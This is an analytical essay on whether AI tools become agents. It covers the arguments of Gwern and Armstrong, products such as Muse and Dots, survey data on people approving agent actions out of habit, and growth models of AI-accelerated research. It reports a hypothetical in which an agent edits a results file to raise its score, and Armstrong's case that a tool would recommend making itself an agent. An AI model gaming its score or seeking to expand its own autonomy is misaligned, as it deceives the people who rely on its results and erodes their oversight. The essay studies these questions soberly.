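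Soares later offered a more specific reason to expect goals. He uses "wanting" in a behavioural sense: a system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People might say a blender wanted to blend apples if it crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with fruit and plugged itself in. Soares argues that long tasks in the real world are full of unexpected obstacles, so a system that completes them reliably must keep returning to some target. He therefore sees being good at long tasks and wanting things as almost the same. He adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for, just as evolution selected people for having descendants and people invented birth control. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, similarly says that AI systems tend to become "more driven"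 as developers train them to be more effective.

This argument is strongest for agents, because they meet the obstacles themselves. When a solver gives a short answer and stops, the persistence comes from the person who returns with the next question. In the training example, it comes from the script that keeps querying the solver until the score reaches 75%. The argument applies to a solver to the extent that a single answer takes long work inside the system, with failed attempts and changes of approach. A solver that spends a week on one question would have to be persistent, in Soares's sense, at least about finding the answer. Ngo's doubts still apply to whether it would also want anything outside the question.

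## The case that tools will be turned into agents

Even a solver with no goals of its own becomes part of an agent once its users connect it to a program that carries out its answers, as Tallinn's "master" program would. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen expected competition to push people into doing this. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons: agents are worth more to their owners, and the freedom to act also makes a system more intelligent. (The "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure comes from the people who build and buy these systems.)

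### People want results

Gwern's economic argument starts from the premise that users want results and accept advice only when nothing can do the whole job for them. Someone who asks a map program for a route wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving, and someone who asks which stock to buy wants to make money. A company that sells an agent to do the whole job will therefore tend to beat one that sells advice, unless its agent is considerably worse.

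A person who approves every step also takes time. If approval accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can cut that delay by at most half. As the program gets faster, the person causes a larger share of the remaining delay, so the owner gains more by removing the person. Genewein and colleagues expect something similar across the economy, where work that still needed people would become a bottleneck, which would increase the pressure to automate it.

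People can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, weaker players left most of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games. The human players now mostly prepare openings.

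Chess and trading suit the argument unusually well because they involve many quick decisions with clear results. A laboratory that needs three years to test a drug gains little if a program orders the trial a day sooner, and it may be happy to pay an expert to read the proposal first. Gwern grants that laws, fear of rare disasters, or worry that one fault could affect many systems at once might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them would always exist.

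### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern considered the argument from intelligence more important. It uses "action" in a very broad sense that includes a system's choices about its own computing and training:

| What the system chooses | Example | What carries out the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input to concentrate on | A translation network looks again at the words that matter most for the next one | The network's own calculation |
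| How long to compute | An image classifier spends more steps on a difficult photo | The network's own calculation |
| Which examples to train on | A classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat asks for more cats | The training program, or a person who finds the photos |
| How to design the next network | A search tries different numbers of layers | A program that trains and tests each design |
| Which experiments to run | A robot arm tries a grip, learns from the result and tries again | A machine or a person in the physical world |

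A system that chooses its own measurements can need far fewer of them. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point to within one degree, knowing only that it lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Testing random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand measurements. A system that can choose will test 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750, and will finish after ten measurements, because each result halves the remaining range. Gwern cites a general result for toy problems of this kind, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

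But a person could take those ten measurements, with less work than taking a thousand. The system only has to recommend the next measurement, and Karnofsky had already allowed a tool to recommend what data to collect. The first two rows of the table require even less. Today's chatbots all select which parts of a text to focus on, and a chatbot that does this and then prints an answer is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

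Gwern's best evidence is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It began by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that the human games had never reached. This is good evidence that systems learn more by trying things out. However, the finished program could still recommend a move to a person and leave it at that, so people can use a system as a tool even if it learned by acting. (Bengio would object to the training, because rewarding a system for winning is one of the ways it might acquire goals.)

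The argument is strongest where learning takes many rounds of trial and error and a person would have to carry out each one. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick anything up, so random movements give it hardly any successes to learn from. It has to try its best guess and adjust based on the result, perhaps thousands of times. Having a person carry out each round would make learning slower and more expensive but not impossible, so the argument from intelligence becomes the economic one here. Designing and testing networks also takes many rounds of trial and error, and a laboratory that automates this work to get a better tool has built a narrow agent for AI research.

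### Agents include tools as a special case

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can send messages and take other actions. If it takes no other actions, it is behaving as a tool. Every strategy open to a tool is therefore also open to an agent, and adding options can't lower the best score:

best score of any agent strategy ≥ best score of any tool strategy

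The proof is valid, but it doesn't show how much better the agent will be, and the two may score the same. It also compares the best possible strategies, which training may not find. Gwern adds two conditions for this reason: the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it must look far enough ahead for exploration to improve its results. An agent with thousands of possible actions and little experience could easily do worse than a tool that only has to answer questions.

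The proof also doesn't establish anything about safety. The same reasoning shows that the worst strategy open to an agent is at least as bad as the worst one open to a tool. The score may also leave out things that people care about. Suppose a company rewards a system for raising a model's test results. If a tool suggested editing the file that contains the results, an engineer would probably refuse, but an agent could edit the file directly, which would give it a higher score and the company a worse model.

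### "Turn me into an agent"

Gwern expected people to want agents. Stuart Armstrong, who co-designed the counterfactual oracle, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a good enough tool would itself recommend agents.

Armstrong argued that if a tool has to find the best plan for almost any goal, using only the resources its owner controls, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. Those resources include money, energy and staff, but also the tool itself, which may be the most capable of them. The more capable the tool, the better this plan looks. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could instead call for someone to copy the software into an agent, or for the owner to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

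The unattended script for the cheaper training run was a small example of this. The argument requires only a tool that ranks plans and includes itself among the available resources. Armstrong went further and wrote that the tool would be "motivated" to become an agent, but ranking plans doesn't imply motivation.

One commenter replied that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent would carry on afterwards. Armstrong answered that the tool could obey the order to stop but first recommend that someone make it an agent. He agreed that he could so far show this only in a toy setup, and that the key question was how well it carried over to real systems. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". What later happened was closer to this gradual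 change than to a tool recommending that it be made an agent.

### Reckless builders and strategic decisions

By 2012, Karnofsky had heard a version of the competition argument, that a team might build an agent to gain power quickly and outrun its rivals. He replied in his essay that such a team would be ignoring the conventional wisdom that it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act before anyone is very sure what it will do. He argued that a team that reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either, and that the world needed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

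This is a good answer to the Singularity Institute, whose theory could only have helped careful builders. It works less well against Gwern, who expected ordinary companies to build agents for willing customers. Security measures against a few reckless programmers would not affect those companies.

Drexler argued that leaders under competitive pressure could still make the strategic decisions, choosing among the options an AI offered. Gwern's chess players likewise chose among a program's suggestions, and eventually they lost games because of their choices. If the same became true of company strategy, leaders who kept the final decision would get worse results. They might still keep it because people value authority for its own sake and the law holds leaders responsible, but not because it helped them compete.

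### From ChatGPT to Dots and Muse

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because it wrote an answer and a person decided what to do with it. Within months, programmers were putting the models behind such chatbots into scaffolds, programs that call a model in a loop and act on its output. The best known, AutoGPT, appeared in March 2023. It prompted a model to divide a goal into steps, carried out each step and gave the model the result. It often repeated itself without making progress, because nobody had trained the model to recover from its own mistakes over a long task.

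That year, participants in the LessWrong discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* compared the forecasts. One credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because people were trying to turn these models into agents as fast as they could.

Developers then began to train models directly for long tasks. From 2024, OpenAI and its competitors used reinforcement learning to reward models for solving problems that took many reasoning steps, and then for programming work in which a model runs commands and reads the results. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that, by the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had about an even chance of completing a software task that would take a person nearly five hours. In practice, people let agents run for much less time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*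 (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But the longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

In 2026 the change reached people who don't program. In September, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), though the number of accounts doesn't show how much people let the agent do. Bell's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps.

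OpenAI introduced its own agents, called Dots, three weeks after Muse. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each Dot has a computer and browser in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after its user closes the chat. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects.

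All this is close to what Gwern's economic argument predicts, but the cost of running agents delayed the change. OpenAI called Dots "compute-heavy" and at first offered them only on more expensive plans, such as one at $100 a month. Forlini writes that it extended them to $20 subscribers on December 2, after making its models more efficient. By OpenAI's measure, its newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much on the more challenging everyday tasks as GPT-6 Astra, the model that first powered Dots.

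### How closely people still check

An agent that asks permission before each action leaves a person some role in deciding whether to act. Coding agents have offered this option long enough for us to see whether people keep using it.

Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking each action in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but some of the difference may be because people who like autonomous agents are more likely to reach 750 sessions.

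Many people who do receive permission requests seem to approve them out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody reads them. But attention also seems to fade during a session. In an experiment with paid testers, about 17% blocked a planted dangerous command early in a session, and only about 5% did so after 50 or more prompts.

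Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was removing most of the prompts. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change, since it says team and enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. But its data on what users do agree fairly well with what developers tell independent researchers.

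Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking defeats the purpose of working faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had allowed all actions in advance, some to avoid hundreds of prompts in a single session.

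Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't necessarily review the agents' actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to look less closely at what the agents asked to do.

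Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They made this adjustment because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

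People have kept more control over decisions about what an agent should do. Claude Code users approve nearly every individual action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and when the work was finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. This gives Drexler some support. However, the analysis excluded automated sessions with nobody present and relied on a model to attribute the decisions. Choosing an approach to a programming task is also very different from setting a company's strategy.

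### Karnofsky's forecast

In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He was right that broadly capable tools would come first, which many people who worried about AI at the time did not expect, and that programmers could separate working out an answer from acting on it. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run a computer inside a scaffold. But this separation also made it easy to add the ability to act, and the leading companies did so within a few years. Karnofsky could fairly reply that none of these systems is yet the AGI he had in mind. However, people seem unlikely to return to tools as the systems improve, because better performance makes checking each step seem less necessary.

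Gwern's economic argument has held up better than the argument from intelligence. As Gwern expected, companies used trial and error to make their models more capable, but the resulting models still work as tools for anyone who wants one. People wanted the work done for them, however, and many stopped approving actions even where the software still let them do so.

None of this settles whether agents are more dangerous. Tools could be much safer and still lose to agents in the market, and Gwern's argument would then be a reason to worry about relying on tools. So far, people have mostly given agents low-risk work. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. However, it relied on Claude to classify the actions and could not see how customers used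 the results.

Agents built from language models also differ from those that Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute argued about. One participant in the 2023 discussion recalled Soares's story of a robot that is told to fill a cauldron and pursues the goal to absurd extremes. The participant expected a robot based on a language model to fill the cauldron without flooding the room, and to stop if asked, because it would understand what people normally mean by the request. Another participant replied that this wouldn't matter if someone trained a far stronger planner with a single simple goal.

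## How much a human step slows self-accelerating research

Gwern's trading program, which is slowed by the person who approves its decisions, illustrates Amdahl's law. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors speeds up only the part of a job they can share, so the rest soon takes up nearly all the time. The same applies to a laboratory where people do part of the research and a solver does the rest.

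### Amdahl's law

Let *h* be the share of the work that people still do, measured by how long it took before the solver arrived. Let *s* be how many times faster the solver makes everything else. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and people still do 40 days of the work, such as choosing experiments and judging results. The solver does the other 60 days of work a hundred times faster, in 0.6 days. The project now takes 40.6 days, a speed-up of about 2.5 times, and even an infinitely fast solver could not get it below 40 days. If people do only five days of the work, the project takes about six days, a speed-up of about 17 times. Reducing the human part therefore saves far more time than improving the solver further.

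In the first case, people now account for more than 98% of the project's duration, although they do no more than before. Waiting for people also counts, so a report that takes an hour to read but sits in an inbox for three days delays the project by three days. Work that people do alongside the research doesn't count, so the guidance Drexler describes, which comes from outside the research process, would keep *h* near zero until someone stopped the work.

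The law assumes that every project needs human and machine work in fixed proportions, but real laboratories can change the mix. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considered the implications of Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that if contributors had spent half their time on work other than writing code, and each line still needed as much of that work as before, their output could not have tripled. So either they had spent much less than half their time on that other work, or each line now needed less of it. But more code isn't the same as more research. Another commenter described testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

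In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones models AI's effect on a research field as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law is the case with the strongest possible bottlenecks.

### Adding the feedback

Amdahl's law compares two speeds for the same piece of work and leaves out the effect of research progress on later research. To include that effect, economists use a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles whenever developers need half as much computing for the same result. By the paper's figures, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 700-fold in seven years.

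In this model, the growth rate of *A* is:

*g* = *c* · *A*^(−β) · *L*^λ

*L* is effective research labour, the combined work of people and AI measured in full-time researchers, and *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. λ is the return on extra effort, which is usually less than one-for-one because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3 as examples, with *H* people and a fixed stock of chips.

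| Who does the research | Effective labour | Effect of each doubling of *A* on the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | *H* | Falls by 19% |
| AI alone | Rises in step with *A* | Rises by 23% |
| People keep a fixed share *h* | At most *H*/*h* | Falls by 19%, after an initial jump |
| The human share shrinks as *A*^(−0.25) | Rises as *A*^0.25 | Falls by 10% |
| The human share shrinks as *A*^(−0.75) | Rises as *A*^0.75 | Rises by 11% |

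When AI does all the work, labour rises with efficiency because the chips that ran 1,000 AI researchers can run 2,000 once the software needs half as much computing. Growth accelerates if λ exceeds β. With the example values, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. If the first took six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three years. This is an intelligence explosion in the model, though physical limits would stop it long before then.

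If people keep a fixed share *h* of the work, *H* people can support the work of at most *H*/*h* researchers, however good the solver becomes. Progress therefore gets a single boost, which can be large, but does not explode. With *h* = 0.05, the cap is 20 times what the people could do alone, and growth becomes about six times as fast. Growth then slows as ideas get harder to find, and returns to its old pace once efficiency has risen 400-fold. If efficiency was tripling every year at the start, that gain would take about two and a half years, compared with 15 for the same people without AI. With *h* = 0.4, the growth rate rises by only 73%, and the boost is gone after efficiency rises roughly sixfold.

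Hiring changes this somewhat, because efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate if the number of people does. In the long run, efficiency's growth rate depends on the pace of hiring and not on *h*, so a smaller human share puts the laboratory further ahead without making it accelerate forever.

The human share need not stay fixed. Suppose, for example, that it shrinks as *A*^(−γ), where a larger γ means a faster decline. The same people can then support labour that grows as *A*^γ, and growth accelerates when γλ exceeds β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, γ must exceed 0.5, so each doubling of efficiency must cut the human share by more than 29%. At that threshold, the share would fall from 40% to 5% as efficiency rose 64-fold. If it fell any faster, growth would accelerate even though people still did part of every project.

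### Two conditions instead of one

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) develops this idea further. Tadepalli objects that the usual model adds up all research labour into one number, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can perform some, and only people can perform the rest.

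For an explosion to happen, then, the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough, and the computing power needed to run AI must also fall fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If AI only learns new tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more of them, and total AI labour does not grow.

Tadepalli also allows for laboratories making up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. For instance, a team with too few people to choose experiments carefully could run more of them instead. A parameter σ measures how well this works. At σ = 0 it doesn't work at all, and the condition on the human share is the same as in the illustration above. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, in a range from 0 to 0.83, and it lowers the required γ from 0.5 to about 0.2. A human step therefore gives less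 protection if researchers can work around it, and how much less depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well.

### Estimates of the returns to research

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to measure. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If it is above one, AI that did all the research would speed itself up. This ratio is close to Burtsev's, which also counts how many AI contributions survive testing. The example values give a ratio of 2, which is on the high side.

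Tadepalli presents several published estimates and a new one. The table's last column shows what each central estimate implies for the illustration, assuming that people and AI cannot replace each other.

| Basis of the estimate | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Cut in the human share that each doubling of efficiency must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 31% |
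| Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 42% |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 44% |
| Mainly the cost of running AI on a fixed test (Tadepalli) | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 48% |
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | No cut is enough |

On the chess estimate, progress would slow even if AI did all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas would grow faster than the AI workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a higher estimate of the feedback's strength, with a range that Tadepalli reports as 1 to 4. Four of these six ranges include values above and below 1, so the evidence doesn't settle whether an explosion is possible even if AI does all the research.

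Estimating how fast the human share is shrinking is harder still, since nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes with about a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled roughly every 131 days since 2023. Based on how the lengths of METR's test tasks vary, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

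Tadepalli attributes a little under half of this trend to better software, which implies that each doubling of efficiency cuts the human share by about 58%. That is more than any estimate in the table requires, except the chess estimate, for which no cut would help. But this figure depends on length being what makes a research task hard for AI. Deciding which line of research to drop might take ten minutes and still be among the last tasks a laboratory would hand over.

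Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but did not become cheaper to run fast enough. Only 7% failed solely because the human tasks shrank too slowly. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and estimates of efficiency growth differ tenfold. If the calculation is roughly right, human work that AI can't yet do is a weaker barrier than many people suppose.

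Using a different approach, Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is still too weak to sustain acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. In their model, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain comes to only 9% a point, while 15% a point would have produced a more than ninefold gain. They add that the gain per point has probably been rising. The threshold depends on how much better AI raises the productivity of the whole research effort, so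 it could be reached with people still doing some of the work.

### Do experiments hold everything up?

AI research needs both ideas and the computing power to test them. If each new idea takes a fixed amount of computing power to test, a laboratory with a million AI researchers and the same chips will soon have a long queue of untested ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of its models. The AI researchers also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

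As Tadepalli acknowledges, his model leaves out experiments, so it may make an explosion look easier than it is. The economists Whitfill and Wu compared how AI companies responded to changes in the prices of research labour and experimental computing, to estimate how far labour can replace computing. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given kind of experiment. Whether this relieves the shortage of computing depends on whether researchers can keep learning from small experiments or have to test ideas on models as large as the ones they want to improve.

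Past progress suggests that model size matters a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work both papers use, retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold was independent of model size. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might therefore overlook its best ideas, or find algorithms that it lacks the computing power to use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build them. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had more reason to look for other methods.

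*Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*, a podcast episode from Forethought (2026), also discusses the problem of small experiment budgets. One of its speakers, Tom Davidson, thinks a shortage of data would not stop an intelligence explosion. AI companies hold most of the data that would settle these disputes, and the episode argues for publishing it.

Researchers also disagree about how much AI progress would speed up if labour became faster while computing stayed scarce. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers who worked five times as fast would double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic's own estimate implied that doubling the pace would take something like a fortyfold speed-up. In the growth model, the first guess corresponds to a λ of about 0.43 and the second to about 0.19. With β at 0.3, fully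 automated research would accelerate under the first and slow down under the second. The conversion is rough, because overall progress also comes from buying more chips.

AI may also speed up only one part of the work. If the cost of training a model has two equal parts and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that part free would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that end once the part AI hasn't improved makes up most of the cost. However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year.

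A human step also slows research less when computing power is scarce, because experiments take longer. If an experiment takes five days and its review takes one, removing the review makes the cycle only 20% faster. If better software cuts the experiment to five hours, the same review takes up most of the cycle, and the laboratory has far more to gain from skipping it.

### Research that cannot happen all at once

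Even with unlimited chips, some research steps have to happen in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell argues that standard growth models miss this. They allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

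Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a laboratory can use at once. Where the ceiling lies depends on the technology for dividing up work and combining the results, such as the software that coordinates a team of AI agents. What happens after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard result holds.
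- If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make research permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell sees two reasons why AI research would run into such a ceiling. Each step of a training run has to wait for the one before it, so more chips allow more runs but don't shorten any single run. Researchers must also learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems could be much better at this than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their experiments. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and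 one Bohr.

Nobody has measured the point at which extra AI agents stop helping with research. Trammell proposes looking for it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. The lack of a measurement is a good reason to doubt forecasts of exactly when an explosion would come, and a weaker reason to think there won't be one.

Human review slows research most when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. A laboratory can hire 1,000 reviewers to read 1,000 unrelated proposals in a day. But if 30 experiments have to run in sequence and someone has to approve each one overnight, the series will take at least a month, however many reviewers there are.

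### Keeping the person while the share shrinks

If a person must install every change, a system can't rewrite itself a thousand times over a weekend, and the person can refuse a change. If people also keep a fixed share of the work, the growth model rules out an explosion as long as the number of people stays fixed.

A rule that requires only that a person approve each new model slows research much less. If the review takes a week, it allows up to 52 generations a year. If each were 20% more efficient than the last, efficiency would rise about 13,000-fold in that year. The review would not prevent a gain that large, though a shortage of ideas might well do so.

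The share can also shrink without anyone breaking the rule. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour on each proposal. In January a proposal contains one change to the training code, and by December it contains 50, with an AI-written summary. A person still approves every change, but the human work per change has fallen by 98%. If efficiency rose eightfold over the same year, γ would be about 1.9, well above what any of the estimates requires. People would no longer be the limit, and whether research accelerated would depend on the cost of running AI, the supply of chips and how well the work could be divided.

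The shrinking human share may never reach zero, although some people expect it to. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to do AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. But research could become much faster before people are removed from it. If a solver works a hundred times faster than people, cutting the human share of the work from 40% to 5% makes research nearly seven times as fast. Removing people entirely would make it about six times as fast again and lift the cap that a fixed human share places on research labour.

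Competition makes this protection hard to keep. A laboratory where people did 40% of the work would soon fall far behind a rival where they did 5%, although both could truthfully say that a person was involved in every project.

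## What solvers have already contributed to AI development

The growth models rest on the assumption that AI can do useful research. Several systems have already done so, roughly as advocates of tool AI imagine. People gave them well-defined problems from AI development and used the answers. The best documented is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini language models. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain how the system works and report improvements to Google's data centres, its chips and the training of Gemini itself.

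### How AlphaEvolve works

An engineer supplies a program that already does the job, even if badly, and marks the parts that may change. The engineer also writes a scoring program, which runs any version and returns one or more numbers, such as how long it took. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks an earlier version from a database and puts it into a prompt, along with other versions that scored well.
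2. A language model reads the prompt and proposes an edit.
3. The scoring program runs the edited version. Easy tests come first, so a faulty version doesn't use up much computing.
4. The new version goes into the database with its score. The database keeps a varied set of good versions and not only the best one, so that the search doesn't settle on a single approach too early.

When an AlphaEvolve search ends, engineers inspect the best version and decide whether to use it. The language model's weights don't change during the search. Many of the model's proposals can be wrong without doing harm, because bad versions score badly and the search moves on to others. A search needs thousands of proposals, and scoring one can take around 100 hours of computing, which AlphaEvolve can spread over many machines.

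One of the problems was to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve had to write a rule for ranking the machines that could take each new job, and the winning rule is very short. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory, then:

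score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The machine with the highest score comes first. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −3, because the job would use half of each. A machine with 2.5 processors and 40 gigabytes free scores about −9. Putting the job there would leave half a processor and 36 gigabytes, a combination that few other jobs could use.

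AlphaEvolve tested its rules in a simulator, using records of past workloads. Engineers then tried the winner on more recent data before installing it everywhere. They preferred it to a neural network trained for the same purpose, partly because they could read it. Novikov and colleagues report four such results from Google's own computing:

| Problem | What the score measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
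| Assigning jobs to machines | Use of capacity in a simulated data centre | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Dividing up a matrix multiplication used to train Gemini | Running time on Google's chips | 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1% |
| The attention calculation in a widely used model | Running time, with outputs checked against the original | 32% faster |
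| A circuit in Google's AI chips | Area and power | A simplification that removed unnecessary bits |

The second result is the clearest case of a system helping to train its own successor. It also saved labour, since the search took days and this kind of work had previously taken engineers several months. But the 23% speed-up shortened training by only 1%, which implies that the multiplication took up about 5% of the training time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The circuit result was even more modest, because Google's ordinary design software found the same simplification at a later stage.

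A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The gain for Gemini was only 1%, probably because Google's engineers had already heavily optimised their training code. The update gives no new figure for Gemini, and Google Cloud advertises AlphaEvolve to businesses with the original 23% and 1%.

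### Where the tool ends

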